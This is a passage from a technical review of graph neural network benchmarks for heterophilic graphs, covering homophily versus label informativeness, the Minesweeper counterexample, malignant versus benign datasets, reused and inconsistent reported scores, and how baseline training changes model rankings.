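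No measure has the highest correlation with accuracy on every type of graph. The linear kernel test ties for the highest correlation on regular graphs and has the lowest on preferential-attachment graphs. LI has the highest correlation on preferential-attachment graphs, where cross-class links follow a pattern it is designed to detect, but ties for second-lowest on regular graphs. Neighbourhood identifiability has the most consistent correlation, which never falls below 0.87. It is also one of the few measures here that take a node's whole neighbourhood into account.

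The Fréchet distances deserve less weight because they depend on the scale on which each measure is expressed. With five equal classes, adjusted homophily equals (edge homophily − 0.2) / 0.8, so the two measures contain the same information and have the same correlation with accuracy. Yet their distances on regular graphs are 0.76 and 0.53, a difference due entirely to scale.

High correlations on GenCat are also easy to achieve. Its setting takes only ten values, and any measure that rises steadily with accuracy will correlate strongly with it. Each generator changes only one setting, so homophily and LI vary together in every experiment except the block-model one.

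### Two readings of one U-shaped curve

The two groups seem to contradict each other most directly on the regular graphs, which come from the 2021 paper. Platonov and colleagues attributed the U-shaped accuracy curve on these graphs to LI, which is also high at both ends of the homophily range. Luan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.62 between LI and GCN's accuracy, compared with 0.75 for edge homophily.

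Both findings can be true, because two curves can turn at about the same place and still differ greatly in height. With cross-class links spread evenly over the other four classes, label informativeness (LI) is 0.83 when edge homophily is 0.95 but at most 0.14 at the heterophilic end.

Accuracy recovers much more than that, probably because nodes at the heterophilic end have about 800 links instead of four, and a GNN can combine weak clues from all of them.

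Suppose we guess a node's class from the number of its neighbours in each class, where the neighbours' classes are known and vary independently. The best guess is the most common class among the neighbours if homophily is above 0.2, and the least common if it is below.

| Edge homophily | LI | Links per node | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.12 | 800 | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 20 | 20% |
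| 0.5 | 0.14 | 8 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 5 | 98% |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 4 | nearly 100% |

At a homophily of 0.005, a node has about four neighbours of its own class and 199 of each other class, so its class is easy to identify from the counts. Yet LI is slightly lower there than at 0.5, where almost a fifth of the guesses are wrong. LI also keeps rising steeply between 0.8 and 0.95, where accuracy can hardly improve further. Both mismatches weaken the linear correlation between LI and accuracy. Class homophily stays at zero throughout the heterophilic end but correlates with GCN's accuracy as well as LI does, so LI's small upturn at that end gave it no advantage in this test.

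These percentages come from guesses based on labels, whereas a GCN has to work with noisy features, so they are not predictions of its accuracy. A direct test would repeat the experiment with the same number of links at every level of homophily. The misprint in Luan and colleagues' formula for LI is not a plausible cause of the low correlation, since adding 2 to every value would not change it.

The low point of the curve has a more precise explanation. In their 2021 paper, Luan and colleagues considered a graph with $C$ classes in which every node has $d$ neighbours and a share $h$ of them belong to its own class. Averaging a node's label with its neighbours' labels gives the node's own class an expected share $a=(1+hd)/(1+d)$ of the average, and each other class a share $b=(1-a)/(C-1)$. They proved that the expected similarity between two nodes of the same class then exceeds that between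 nodes of different classes by

$$(a-b)^2.$$

This is zero when the number of same-class neighbours, plus one for the node itself, equals the number of neighbours from each of the other classes. With five classes and 14 neighbours, for example, a node might have two neighbours of its own class and three of each other class. The average, which includes the node itself, then contains three nodes of every class and gives no information about the node's own class. Homophily in this example is 1/7, or about 0.14, which is within the range where GCN's accuracy was lowest, 0.1 to 0.2.

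LI reaches zero at 0.2 instead, because it leaves out the node itself. The level of homophily at which accuracy is lowest therefore depends partly on the model, so a measure calculated from the graph alone cannot locate it exactly for every GNN.

### Minesweeper's neighbours are informative, but their labels are not

Minesweeper is the clearest counterexample to label informativeness (LI) as a predictor of accuracy. Its LI is 0.00 because the mines are placed at random. In a 2023 comparison by Platonov and colleagues, GCN still reached a ROC AUC of 89.8%, while a ResNet that ignores the graph scored 50.9%, barely better than guessing.

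In Minesweeper, the information about a cell's class is in its neighbours' features, which give the number of mines around each neighbour. If a neighbour away from the border shows the number $k$, then $k$ of its eight neighbours are mines, so each has a $k/8$ probability of being one. A zero means that the cell is safe, while a four raises the probability of a mine from 20% to 50%. On average, one visible number removes about 15% of the uncertainty about a cell's class. If LI used neighbours' features instead of their classes, it would therefore be about 0.15 for these neighbours, higher than the ordinary LI of Roman-empire.

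Luan and colleagues' own results support this explanation. A linear classifier scored 50.6% on the original features and 82.0% on features averaged over neighbours. LINKX, which uses a cell's own features and its list of neighbours but does not average the neighbours' features, scored only 56.8%, so knowing which cells are adjacent helps little when the model does not use those cells' features.

A measure based only on labels and links cannot detect this, so edges may still be useful when LI is zero. Platonov and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out node features, which they say are harder to summarise because their type and scale differ between datasets. Classifier-based measures include features and should detect differences like the gap between 50.6% and 82.0%.

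*ASEHybrid*, which proposes a GNN that uses geometric properties of a graph, gives a more general criterion. If $Y$ stands for all the labels, $X$ for all the features and $E$ for the edges, the edges can improve the best possible predictions only if

$$I(Y;E\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,E)$$

is greater than zero. This is the reduction in uncertainty from learning the edges when the features are already known. In Minesweeper the reduction is large, because the numbers are useful only to a model that knows which cells they are next to.

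But the paper then treats LI as a practical stand-in for this quantity and reaches the opposite conclusion. It says that Minesweeper's node features are highly predictive on their own and that the edges add nothing, because all its models score about 80% accuracy. Always answering "no mine" also scores 80%, so these results don't show that the features are predictive.

Artificial graphs could separate these effects. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Probabilistic Reasoning on Graph Data* (2025) uses the Ising model to generate labels on a grid. One setting controls how strongly neighbouring labels agree or disagree, and another controls how much a node's label depends on its own underlying feature. The generator can also add noise to the features given to the classifier. Averaging over neighbours then gives a better estimate of a node's underlying feature, so neighbours can be useful even if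 their labels are not.

### Evidence from real datasets

Real datasets vary in many ways at once, so correlations across them are harder to interpret. Sharma and Sharma tested whether homophily predicts when adding up the representations of a node's neighbours works better than averaging them. They compared GIN, a GNN that normally adds, with a version that averages. Across 24 datasets, the Spearman correlation between edge homophily and the advantage of adding was 0.46.

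This correlation is a weak guide for choosing a model. Averaging beat adding by 10.5 points on Minesweeper, where edge homophily is 0.68, and adding beat averaging by 4.9 points on Roman-empire, where it is 0.05. The 24 datasets also include four friendship networks from American colleges, all with edge homophily near 0.5, and adding won by 7 to 10 points on each. Counting such similar graphs as separate evidence makes the correlation look more certain than it is. Sharma and Sharma conclude that how well LI predicts the better choice depends on the datasets in the benchmark.

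*ASEHybrid* reports that changing a graph's edges helps most on graphs with high label informativeness (LI). Its rewiring raised accuracy from 48.1% to 64.5% on Chameleon and from 32.1% to 55.3% on Squirrel, but only from 58.9% to 59.2% on Texas. However, Sharma and Sharma's LI values are 0.05 for Chameleon, 0.00 for Squirrel and 0.15 for Texas, so the largest gain came on the graph with the lowest LI.

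Leakage may explain the gains better. The rewiring can remove only edges whose two ends have three links or fewer in total. Such edges are rare in Chameleon and Squirrel, so almost all the benefit must come from the edges it adds, which join nodes with similar positions in the graph. Duplicated pages with identical links have nearly identical positions, so many of the new edges may join a test page to a labelled copy of itself.

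### Differences between nodes in the same graph

One number for a whole graph also hides differences between its nodes. Local homophily is the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own class. Earlier studies found that GNNs did worse on nodes with low local homophily in homophilic graphs, and one found that they did worse on nodes with high local homophily in heterophilic graphs. This suggested that GNNs might have difficulty with nodes whose local homophily is unusual for their graph.

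Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, tested this explanation with six GNNs and an MLP on five datasets. They registered their analysis plan in advance and ran each model on each dataset 30 times. In each dataset, they compared the whole test set with its less typical nodes, meaning those with the lowest local homophily in homophilic graphs and the highest in heterophilic ones.

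They measured performance by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight and penalises both missed nodes and false positives. They also adjusted for the mix of classes, since the unusual nodes might simply belong to harder classes. The table shows the adjusted gaps in points, where a positive number means the model did worse on the unusual nodes.

| Dataset | Unusual nodes | MLP | GCN | GraphSAGE | H2GCN |
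|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | low homophily | +19.7 | +36.4 | +35.0 | +29.8 |
| ogbn-arxiv | low homophily | +10.6 | +35.0 | +36.6 | +29.9 |
| Roman-empire | high homophily | −2.2 | −9.6 | +10.6 | +3.0 |
| Amazon-ratings | high homophily | −18.5 | −50.9 | −32.4 | −28.5 |
| arXiv-year | high homophily | +1.5 | +6.1 | +0.1 | +2.5 |

Low local homophily explains most of the pattern in these gaps better than rarity does. If rarity were the main cause, all the gaps should be clearly positive, but every model did much better on the unusual nodes in Amazon-ratings, and the gaps for the other two heterophilic graphs are small or mixed.

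Averaging over neighbours is only part of why these nodes are hard. The MLP never uses the edges, yet its gap on PubMed is more than half as large as GCN's. PubMed is a citation network, and a paper that mostly cites papers on other topics may also have an unusual vocabulary.

The comparison of homophily with rarity is imperfect. In PubMed, the nodes that Ness and colleagues call rare, those with local homophily below 0.25, make up 13.7% of the graph, while those between 0.25 and 0.5 make up only 2.7%.

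A second experiment avoids some of this difficulty. Ness and colleagues kept trained GCN and GraphSAGE models fixed and rewired the graphs to make unusual nodes slightly more typical, without changing any node's number of links. Performance improved on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, where the rewiring raised these nodes' local homophily, but fell on arXiv-year, where it lowered their local homophily. Rewiring the same number of links without changing local homophily did not account for these effects.

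Ness and colleagues also tested whether averaging destroys the information needed to classify the difficult nodes. They froze the part of each model that uses the graph and retrained only the classifier on top, giving more weight to the local-homophily groups with the largest errors. For GraphSAGE on PubMed, this raised macro-F1 on the unusual nodes from 53.2 to 68.8, almost as much as retraining the whole model did. Much of the information had therefore survived averaging, but the original classifier had not used it well.

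The improvement often came with lower accuracy on other nodes, and results varied between datasets. The method also isn't ready for practical use, because assigning nodes to groups requires the true labels of their neighbours, including labels from the test set. Still, low accuracy on heterophilic nodes does not prove that a GNN needs a different way of combining neighbours, since in some cases training the classifier differently recovers much of the loss.

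## Whether the edges help at all

Homophily and label informativeness only indirectly measure whether a graph's edges are useful. A more direct test is to train the same GNN with and without the edges and compare accuracy. If the version without edges is more accurate, another GNN's high score on that dataset is hard to interpret, because that GNN may use the edges well or may have learned to ignore them.

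### The same network with and without edges

*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (2020) used an MLP this way as a sanity check. The MLP scored only about 51% and 21% on two node classification datasets, which suggested that the graph is needed for those tasks.

Luan and colleagues made the comparison stricter by pairing each GNN with a graph-free model that differs from it in one respect. Let $X$ hold the node features and let $\hat A$ be the matrix that averages each node with its neighbours. Their first pair is a two-layer GCN and a two-layer MLP:

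$$\text{GCN: } \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W_0)\,W_1\right),\qquad \text{MLP: } \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(X W_0)\,W_1\right).$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns the outputs into class probabilities. Deleting $\hat A$ from the GCN gives the MLP, so any difference in accuracy comes from the averaging. The second, simpler pair is SGC, which averages once and applies a linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A X W_0)$, and the linear classifier alone, $\mathrm{softmax}(X W_0)$.

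A graph model and the MLP it is compared with should be tuned separately, since settings that suit one may not suit the other. With Platonov and colleagues' settings, GCN beat the MLP on filtered Squirrel by 30.4% to 26.2%. After Luan and colleagues searched over learning rate, weight decay and dropout, the MLP beat GCN by 38.3% to 37.3%.

### Harmful, helpful and ambiguous edges

Luan and colleagues ran both pairs on 27 datasets. They counted six as homophilic and sorted the other 21 into three groups. They call ten datasets malignant because both GNNs did worse than their graph-free partners, and six benign because both did better. They call the remaining five ambiguous because only one of the two GNNs did better. The table gives examples from each group, with accuracy in percent.

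| Group | Dataset | GCN | MLP | SGC | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Texas | 83.11 | 92.26 | 83.28 | 93.77 |
| Malignant | Actor | 35.51 | 38.58 | 25.26 | 34.53 |
| Malignant | Roman-empire | 48.92 | 66.04 | 44.60 | 64.12 |
| Malignant | BlogCatalog | 79.67 | 92.97 | 71.07 | 91.86 |
| Benign | Chameleon, original | 64.18 | 46.72 | 64.86 | 45.01 |
| Benign | Chameleon, filtered | 41.46 | 38.06 | 44.00 | 35.72 |
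| Benign | Amazon-ratings | 50.05 | 49.55 | 40.69 | 38.60 |
| Ambiguous | Penn94 | 82.08 | 74.68 | 67.06 | 73.72 |
| Ambiguous | Pokec | 70.30 | 62.13 | 52.88 | 59.89 |
| Ambiguous | Squirrel, filtered | 37.33 | 38.30 | 37.54 | 30.14 |

BlogCatalog is a social network of bloggers. The other malignant datasets are Cornell, Wisconsin, Genius, two more social networks (Deezer-Europe and Flickr) and BGP, a graph of internet routing.

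The groups depend only on which model scored higher, however small the gap. GCN's lead on Amazon-ratings is half a point, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.8 across splits. On filtered Squirrel, the MLP leads GCN by one point, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.9. If GCN had scored slightly higher there, the dataset would be classed as benign. The gaps of 13 to 17 points on BlogCatalog and Roman-empire are far too large for such small differences to reverse.

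The test also cannot distinguish useful edges from leakage. Edges raised GCN's accuracy by 17.5 points on the original Chameleon but by 3.4 on the filtered version. On Squirrel, they raised it by 13.5 points on the original and lowered it by one point on the filtered version. The original versions are benign in this scheme largely because a page's links can identify its duplicates.

Luan and colleagues attribute the disagreement in the ambiguous group to an interaction between the graph and a model's non-linearity, which they say no theory yet explains. But their two GNNs also differ in how far they look, because the GCN averages twice and so uses nodes two steps away, while SGC averages once and uses only direct neighbours. The task on Penn94 and Pokec is to predict a user's gender, and on such networks people two steps away can be more informative than direct friends. Distance could therefore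 explain the pattern just as well as non-linearity. Testing a linear model that averages twice would separate the two explanations.

### Which group makes a better benchmark

Luan and colleagues argue that only malignant and ambiguous datasets are real challenges, and that researchers should not use benign ones to test models for heterophily. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* similarly requires a good model to do significantly better than the baselines on heterophilic graphs, especially malignant and ambiguous ones, and at least as well on homophilic graphs.

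This is nearly the opposite of the requirement that Platonov and colleagues set for their replacement datasets. If an ordinary GCN already benefits from a graph's edges, a specialized model's success on that graph does not show that its design was necessary. But if the edges only do harm, the dataset measures how well GNNs ignore their main source of extra information.

A malignant dataset can still provide good evidence if researchers compare the specialised model with a well-tuned MLP as well as with GCN. On Texas, for example, a new model that scores 90% beats GCN by seven points but still loses to an MLP, which doesn't use the hyperlinks.

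### Eleven specialised models against four simple ones

Luan and colleagues then compared their four simple networks with 11 models proposed for heterophilic graphs or commonly used on them. For each dataset, they ranked the 11 models and the best and worst of the simple networks, 13 entries in all. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

| Model | All datasets | Malignant | Benign | Ambiguous | Homophilic |
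|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM-GCN | 2.85 | 1.60 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 5.17 |
| FSGNN | 4.39 | 4.56 | 3.17 | 8.00 | 4.17 |
| GloGNN | 5.55 | 6.33 | 5.75 | 1.25 | 7.50 |
| FAGCN | 5.71 | 5.60 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 3.50 |
| **Best simple network** | **5.85** | **6.10** | **5.67** | **5.80** | **5.67** |
| BernNet | 6.20 | 5.20 | 7.50 | 6.33 | 6.50 |
| JacobiConv | 6.33 | 7.30 | 7.17 | 4.00 | 5.83 |
| LINKX | 6.67 | 9.80 | 2.33 | 3.20 | 8.67 |
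| H2GCN | 6.92 | 6.50 | 7.33 | 4.50 | 8.00 |
| GPR-GNN | 7.07 | 5.30 | 6.67 | 6.00 | 11.33 |
| GBK-GNN | 7.35 | 7.33 | 9.25 | 11.00 | 5.50 |
| APPNP | 8.41 | 7.90 | 9.83 | 8.40 | 7.83 |

Luan and colleagues say that only ACM-GCN, FSGNN and GloGNN rank above the best simple network overall, but FAGCN also ranks slightly above it in their table. They call a model effective if it beats the best simple network on malignant and ambiguous graphs and at least matches it elsewhere. By average rank, only ACM-GCN meets that definition. FSGNN falls short on ambiguous graphs, and GloGNN falls short on every group except the ambiguous graphs.

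ACM-GCN comes from *Revisiting Heterophily For Graph Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. Each layer computes three versions of a node's representation: the average over the node and its neighbours, the node's own representation minus that average, and the node's own representation unchanged. The layer then adds the three with weights that it learns separately for each node. This lets it treat a node with similar neighbours differently from one with dissimilar neighbours, which it could not do with one weight per version for the whole graph.

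The subtraction can recover information that averaging hides. In the earlier example of five papers whose citations all cross between fields, averaging put biology paper A at −0.9, below both physics papers. Subtracting each average from the paper's own score gives 0.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for the biology papers and −0.7 for both physics papers, so a simple cut-off separates the fields again.

ACM-GCN scored higher than the best simple network on 24 of the 27 datasets, including all ten malignant ones. Because it can keep a node's own representation unchanged, it could match an MLP by ignoring the graph. But it beat the better of the two graph-free models by 5.9 points on Roman-empire, 4.7 on Genius and 4.4 on BlogCatalog, which suggests that the edges helped.

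The large ambiguous graphs provide the strongest evidence because their sampling noise is tiny. On Pokec, the best simple network scored 70.3%, ACM-GCN 81.1% and GloGNN 83.1%. On the patent graph snap-patents, the scores were 35.8%, 54.8% and 62.1%. Some specialised methods therefore help, at least compared with a plain GCN or MLP.

That comparison leaves out GraphSAGE, the standard GNN that had already done well on heterophilic graphs. Luan and colleagues used Platonov and colleagues' splits for the five replacement datasets, so the two papers' scores are comparable. Platonov and colleagues' GraphSAGE beat ACM-GCN on all five, by 85.7% to 71.9% on Roman-empire and by 76.4 to 62.9 points of ROC AUC on Questions. Their GraphSAGE had extra components, such as skip connections, that Luan and colleagues removed from the simple networks, so the gap reflects training as much as design. Still, ACM-GCN's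 first place does not show that it beats standard GNNs in general.

ACM-GCN also had an advantage over most of its rivals because Luan and colleagues reported the best result from its several variants on each dataset. They did the same for GloGNN, but most other models had only one version. The best simple network has the same advantage, since it is the best of four.

### Which scores came from new runs

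Luan and colleagues describe their comparison as a re-evaluation with tuned hyperparameters, but some scores appear to come from earlier papers. FSGNN's five scores on the replacement datasets (79.92, 52.74, 90.08, 82.76 and 78.86) match Platonov and colleagues' to the last digit. So do the scores of the other heterophily-specific models that both papers tested. New training runs with a different tuning procedure would almost never reproduce so many scores exactly. The two papers' FSGNN scores differ on filtered Squirrel, so Luan and colleagues probably reran the model there.

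The reused scores matter because Platonov and colleagues had tuned these models only lightly. On five of the 27 datasets, newly tuned simple networks and a newly run ACM-GCN are therefore compared with older scores for most of the other models.

Luan and colleagues probably also carried over the MLP's score on Texas, 92.26%, from the 2022 paper *Revisiting Heterophily For Graph Neural Networks*. HyperAI's list of published results, *Node Classification On Texas 60 20 20 Random*, attributes the same score to that paper, with the same standard deviation of 0.71. Even without the MLP result, the dataset's edges would still look harmful, because the linear classifier scored higher, at 93.77%.

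Other entries are hard to explain if one set of runs produced the whole table. GloGNN has no score on filtered Chameleon, which has 890 nodes, supposedly because it ran out of memory, but it does have one on snap-patents, which has 2.9 million nodes. GPR-GNN scored 67.6% on the homophilic citation network CiteSeer, almost nine points below the MLP, although it can learn to give neighbours no weight. It may have been trained on far fewer labels.

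The WebKB scores also show that models were tested on test sets of different sizes. When accuracy is averaged over ten test sets of equal size, the total number of correct predictions must be a whole number, so each size allows only certain averages. On Wisconsin, some scores fit ten test sets of 80 pages, while others fit ten sets of 51.

| Model | Accuracy on Wisconsin (%) | Correct predictions that give this score |
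|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.50 | 604 of 800 |
| H2GCN | 87.50 | 700 of 800 |
| FAGCN | 89.75 | 718 of 800 |
| ACM-GCN | 97.50 | 780 of 800 |
| FSGNN | 89.22 | 455 of 510 |
| GBK-GNN | 85.10 | 434 of 510 |
| APPNP | 85.29 | 435 of 510 |
| LINKX | 83.53 | 426 of 510 |

None of these scores is consistent with the other test-set size. A test set of 51 pages matches the 20% that Luan and colleagues describe, but 80 pages is almost a third of the graph.

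The larger test sets probably come from code meant to take the same number of training pages from each class. Sixty percent of Wisconsin's 251 pages, shared among five classes, is about 30 per class. Two classes have only 10 and 21 pages, so the training set gets 121 pages instead of 151. After 50 pages go to validation, 80 remain for testing. The same rule gives 61 test pages on Texas, which fits GCN's score (507 of 610). Cornell's scores also fit 61 test pages, but the rule predicts 47, so the explanation may be incomplete.

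If this is what happened, the larger test sets are also easier. The code removes equal numbers of pages from each class, which raises the largest class's share of the remaining pages from 47% to about 68% in Wisconsin and from 55% to about 81% in Texas. Always choosing the largest class would then score about 81% on Texas, barely below GCN's 83.1%. The easier test sets would also explain why the MLP scored about ten points more on Texas than in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

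Comparisons between GCN and ACM-GCN on these graphs are still fair because both were tested on the larger test sets. But FSGNN's lower scores on the three WebKB graphs are weak evidence that it is worse than ACM-GCN. Average ranks hide this problem and also leave out datasets where a model has no score. FSGNN's average covers 23 datasets and GloGNN's covers 20, and a low rank is easier to get on a dataset where fewer models have scores.

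### Harmful to which network?

Edges cannot make the best possible predictor worse, because it could always ignore them. When a GCN performs worse than an MLP, it is using the edges badly, but the edges may still contain information about the classes.

On BlogCatalog, for example, GCN scored 13 points below the MLP, so Luan and colleagues call the graph's edges harmful. But at least seven of the 11 specialised models beat the MLP, which scored 93.0%. H2GCN scored 97.1%, FAGCN 97.3%, and even LINKX, one of the weakest models on malignant graphs overall, scored 95.8%. The edges are evidently useful to networks that do not have to blend a node with its neighbours in every layer.

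Luan and colleagues themselves argued in 2021 that subtracting neighbours' features can fix some cases of harmful heterophily, so the harm depends on the operation as well as the graph. "Malignant" is therefore best read as "bad for GCN and SGC". Even that can depend on how a researcher builds and trains the GCN. With the extra components that Platonov and colleagues used, GCN beat a graph-free network on Roman-empire.

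If there is no leakage and a GCN reliably beats an equally well-tuned MLP, the edges must have helped it. This comparison is therefore better at showing that edges are useful than at showing that they are not.

### Replacing the edges or the features

Removing the edges is only one way to change a dataset. In *Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning*, Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2022) applied several changes to graph datasets and grouped the datasets by how much each change affected GNN performance. Coupette and colleagues built RINGS, a framework based on a similar idea. They argue that accuracy on a good benchmark should depend on both the edges and the features, so damaging either should lower it.

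Their main experiment compared each original dataset with five altered versions:

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Empty graph | the original features and no edges |
| Complete graph | the original features, with every pair of nodes linked |
| Random graph | the original features and random edges |
| Complete features | the original edges, with a unique identifier for each node as its features |
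| Random features | the original edges and random numbers as features |

For each version, they tuned GCN, GAT and GIN from scratch, trying 64 combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation. They then retrained the tuned models on different splits and random seeds, and kept the architecture with the best average over 100 runs. Without separate tuning, a model might do badly on the altered graph merely because its settings were chosen for the real one.

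They compared the whole distributions of scores from two versions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is the largest difference, at any score, between the shares of each version's runs that fell at or below that score. To test whether chance could produce such a difference, they shuffled the runs between the two versions 10,000 times. They required significance at the 1% level after correcting for the number of comparisons.

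Coupette and colleagues applied this to 13 datasets in which the task is to classify whole graphs, such as molecules or discussion threads. Only three met their full standard, which required the original version to beat every altered one. One was NCI1, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits the growth of lung cancer cells. The best model's accuracy was 76.9% on the original, 68.1% with every pair of atoms linked, 64.8% with random edges and 56.3% without edges. Replacing each atom's real features with a unique identifier lowered accuracy to 67.0%.

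In five datasets, neither the edges nor the features were shown to be informative. In others, only one was. On Enzymes, where models classify proteins by the reactions they catalyze, removing the edges raised accuracy from 57.2% to 61.5%. On the protein dataset DD, random edges raised accuracy from 69.1% to 76.7%.

None of the 13 datasets is for heterophilic node classification, so RINGS has no findings yet about heterophily benchmarks. Coupette and colleagues leave node-level tasks to future work, but note that the comparison of scores applies directly to such tasks.

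Their second measure, mode complementarity, would need more adaptation. It asks whether the edges and the features tell different stories about which nodes are close together. For a graph with $n$ nodes, let $d_S(i,j)$ be the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$ according to the edges, and $d_F(i,j)$ the distance according to their features, each scaled so that the largest distance is 1. The measure is the average difference,

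$$\gamma=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left|d_S(i,j)-d_F(i,j)\right|.$$

A value near 0 means that the edges and features contain much the same information. The calculation needs no trained model, but it ignores the labels. It would give the same value to a citation graph whether the task was to predict a paper's subject or its year of publication, even though those tasks differ greatly in homophily. It could show that a graph's edges add information beyond its features, but not that they help with a particular classification task.

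The comparison of scores is more promising for heterophily. For a GCN, the empty graph reproduces Luan and colleagues' test. The random graph would add a useful control for malignant datasets. If GCN did better with the real edges than with random ones but still lost to the MLP, the edges would contain information that blending partly wastes. If it did equally badly on both graphs, there would be no sign that GCN benefits from the real edges. The random graph should keep each node's number of links the same as in the real graph, so that differences in those numbers can't affect the comparison.

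## How baseline training changes the ranking

A weak baseline can make a new model look better than it is, and GCN's reported accuracy on Roman-empire shows how much a baseline can vary. Luan and colleagues report 48.9%, Platonov and colleagues report 73.7%, and Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, report 91.3%. All three groups used the same graph, features and classes, and trained on half of the nodes. Networks that ignore the edges score about 66%, so the edges seem to hurt accuracy in the first paper and help in the other two.

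### Three networks that share a name

The three groups trained quite different networks under the name GCN.

| Paper | GCN (%) | Graph-free network (%) | Graph layers | Other parts of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | 48.9 | 66.0 | 2 | none |
| Platonov and colleagues | 73.7 | 65.9 | 1 to 5 | two-layer MLP, layer normalisation, input added to output |
| Luo and colleagues | 91.3 | not trained | 9 | batch normalisation, input added through its own weight matrix |

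Normalisation rescales the values inside a network so that they stay in a similar range during training. Skip connections, also called residual connections, add a layer's input to its output. Platonov and colleagues add the input unchanged, while Luo and colleagues first multiply it by a learned matrix.

Tuning the plain network better does not close the gap. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing to the Top*, searched 540 combinations of optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, dropout and width for a two-layer GCN without any of these additions. The best scored 48.9%, the same as Luan and colleagues' GCN, and their MLP scored 66.2%. The low score is therefore a fair measure of a plain two-layer GCN, and the higher scores come from networks with more components.

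Luan and colleagues class Roman-empire as malignant, but Platonov and colleagues' GCN beats a graph-free network on it by eight points. Luo and colleagues' GCN scores about 25 points higher than any reported graph-free network. That 25-point gap compares results from different papers, and a graph-free network might do better with Luo and colleagues' training. But Platonov and colleagues' graph-free ResNet already had skip connections, normalisation and a width of 512, and it scored no higher than the plain MLPs. These additions evidently help a network use the edges much more than they help it use the features alone.

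### A wide search for three old models

Many papers had reported that graph transformers, which let each node draw on any other node in the graph, beat GNNs at node classification. Luo and colleagues suspected that the GNNs had been poorly trained, so they retrained GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT on 18 datasets, including filtered Squirrel and Chameleon, four of the five replacement datasets (all but Tolokers) and the social network Pokec.

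For each model and dataset, the search covered:

- three learning rates and three widths
- four dropout rates (the share of values that training randomly sets to zero, so that the network does not depend on a few of them)
- batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither
- residual connections or none
- one to ten layers, plus 12, 15 and 20 on heterophilic graphs

Even without the three extra depths, that makes 2,160 combinations, though Luo and colleagues do not report trying every one. They chose settings by validation score and averaged five runs from different starting weights. They retrained the transformers with the same search space, plus each transformer's own settings, but copied the heterophily-specific models' scores from earlier papers.

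The table gives accuracy in percent, or ROC AUC for Minesweeper and Questions.

| Model | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, filtered | Amazon-ratings | Roman-empire | Minesweeper | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.0 | 46.3 | 53.8 | 91.3 | 97.9 | 79.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 40.8 | 44.8 | 55.4 | 91.1 | 97.8 | 77.2 |
| GAT | 41.7 | 44.1 | 55.5 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 78.0 |
| Best retrained transformer | 42.7 | 45.2 | 55.0 | 92.7 | 97.5 | 78.9 |
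| Best of five specialised GNNs, copied | 39.0 | 40.6 | 52.7 | 79.9 | 90.1 | 78.9 |

A standard GNN came first on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, Roman-empire, the transformer Polynormer led GCN by 1.4 points. Several of the wins are too small to be meaningful. GCN's lead over Polynormer on Questions is 0.08 points, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, and the leads on Amazon-ratings and Minesweeper are also below one point. The improvement over earlier GCN results is much more convincing, at 17.6 points on Roman-empire and 8.1 on Minesweeper.

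The last row makes the specialised models look weaker than they are on the two filtered datasets. It leaves out FAGCN, the best model on both in Platonov and colleagues' comparison, and uses their H2GCN scores instead of the much higher ones that Luan and colleagues later got. GCN beats those later H2GCN scores by about two points on filtered Squirrel and three on filtered Chameleon, but these graphs are small enough that either gap could be due to chance.

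Pokec matters more because it is large enough that its results have almost no sampling noise. It gave some of the best evidence for specialised models in Luan and colleagues' re-evaluation, where GloGNN scored 83.1% and a plain GCN scored 70.3%. But Luo and colleagues' GCN scored 86.3%. Although the splits may differ, because they followed another paper's evaluation settings, the specialised models' large lead over GCN on Pokec seems to have depended on a weak GCN.

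### A residual connection with its own weights

Luo and colleagues then removed one component at a time from their finished networks. Without residual connections, GCN's score fell from 91.27% to 74.84% on Roman-empire and from 97.86 to 86.45 points on Minesweeper. Removing dropout lowered its Roman-empire score by 6.2 points, and removing normalisation lowered it by less than one.

Leaving out normalisation and dropout, a layer of their GCN computes

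$$h_v' = \sigma\left(h_v W_r + \sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat d_u \hat d_v}}\,h_u W\right),$$

where $h_v$ is node $v$'s current representation and $\hat d_v$ is its number of neighbours plus one. The sum includes $v$ itself, with weight $1/\hat d_v$. Collecting everything that multiplies $h_v$ gives

$$h_v' = \sigma\left(h_v\left(W_r+\frac{1}{\hat d_v}W\right) + \sum_{u\in N(v)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat d_u \hat d_v}}\,h_u W\right).$$

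A plain GCN has no $W_r$, so it applies one matrix to both a node and its neighbours, and a word with three neighbours gets a weight of only a quarter in its own sum. Adding $W_r$ gives the node a separate matrix. Zhu and colleagues proposed this ego-neighbour separation for heterophily, and it makes the GCN layer nearly the same as a GraphSAGE layer.

If residual connections help by keeping a node's own features separate from its neighbors', GraphSAGE should gain little from them, because it already has a separate weight matrix for the node itself. The ablations mostly fit this prediction. The table shows how many points each model lost when Luo and colleagues removed its residual connections.

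| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 16.4 | 5.5 | best version had none |
| Minesweeper | 11.4 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Pokec | 6.7 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Questions | 3.2 | 2.8 | best version had none |
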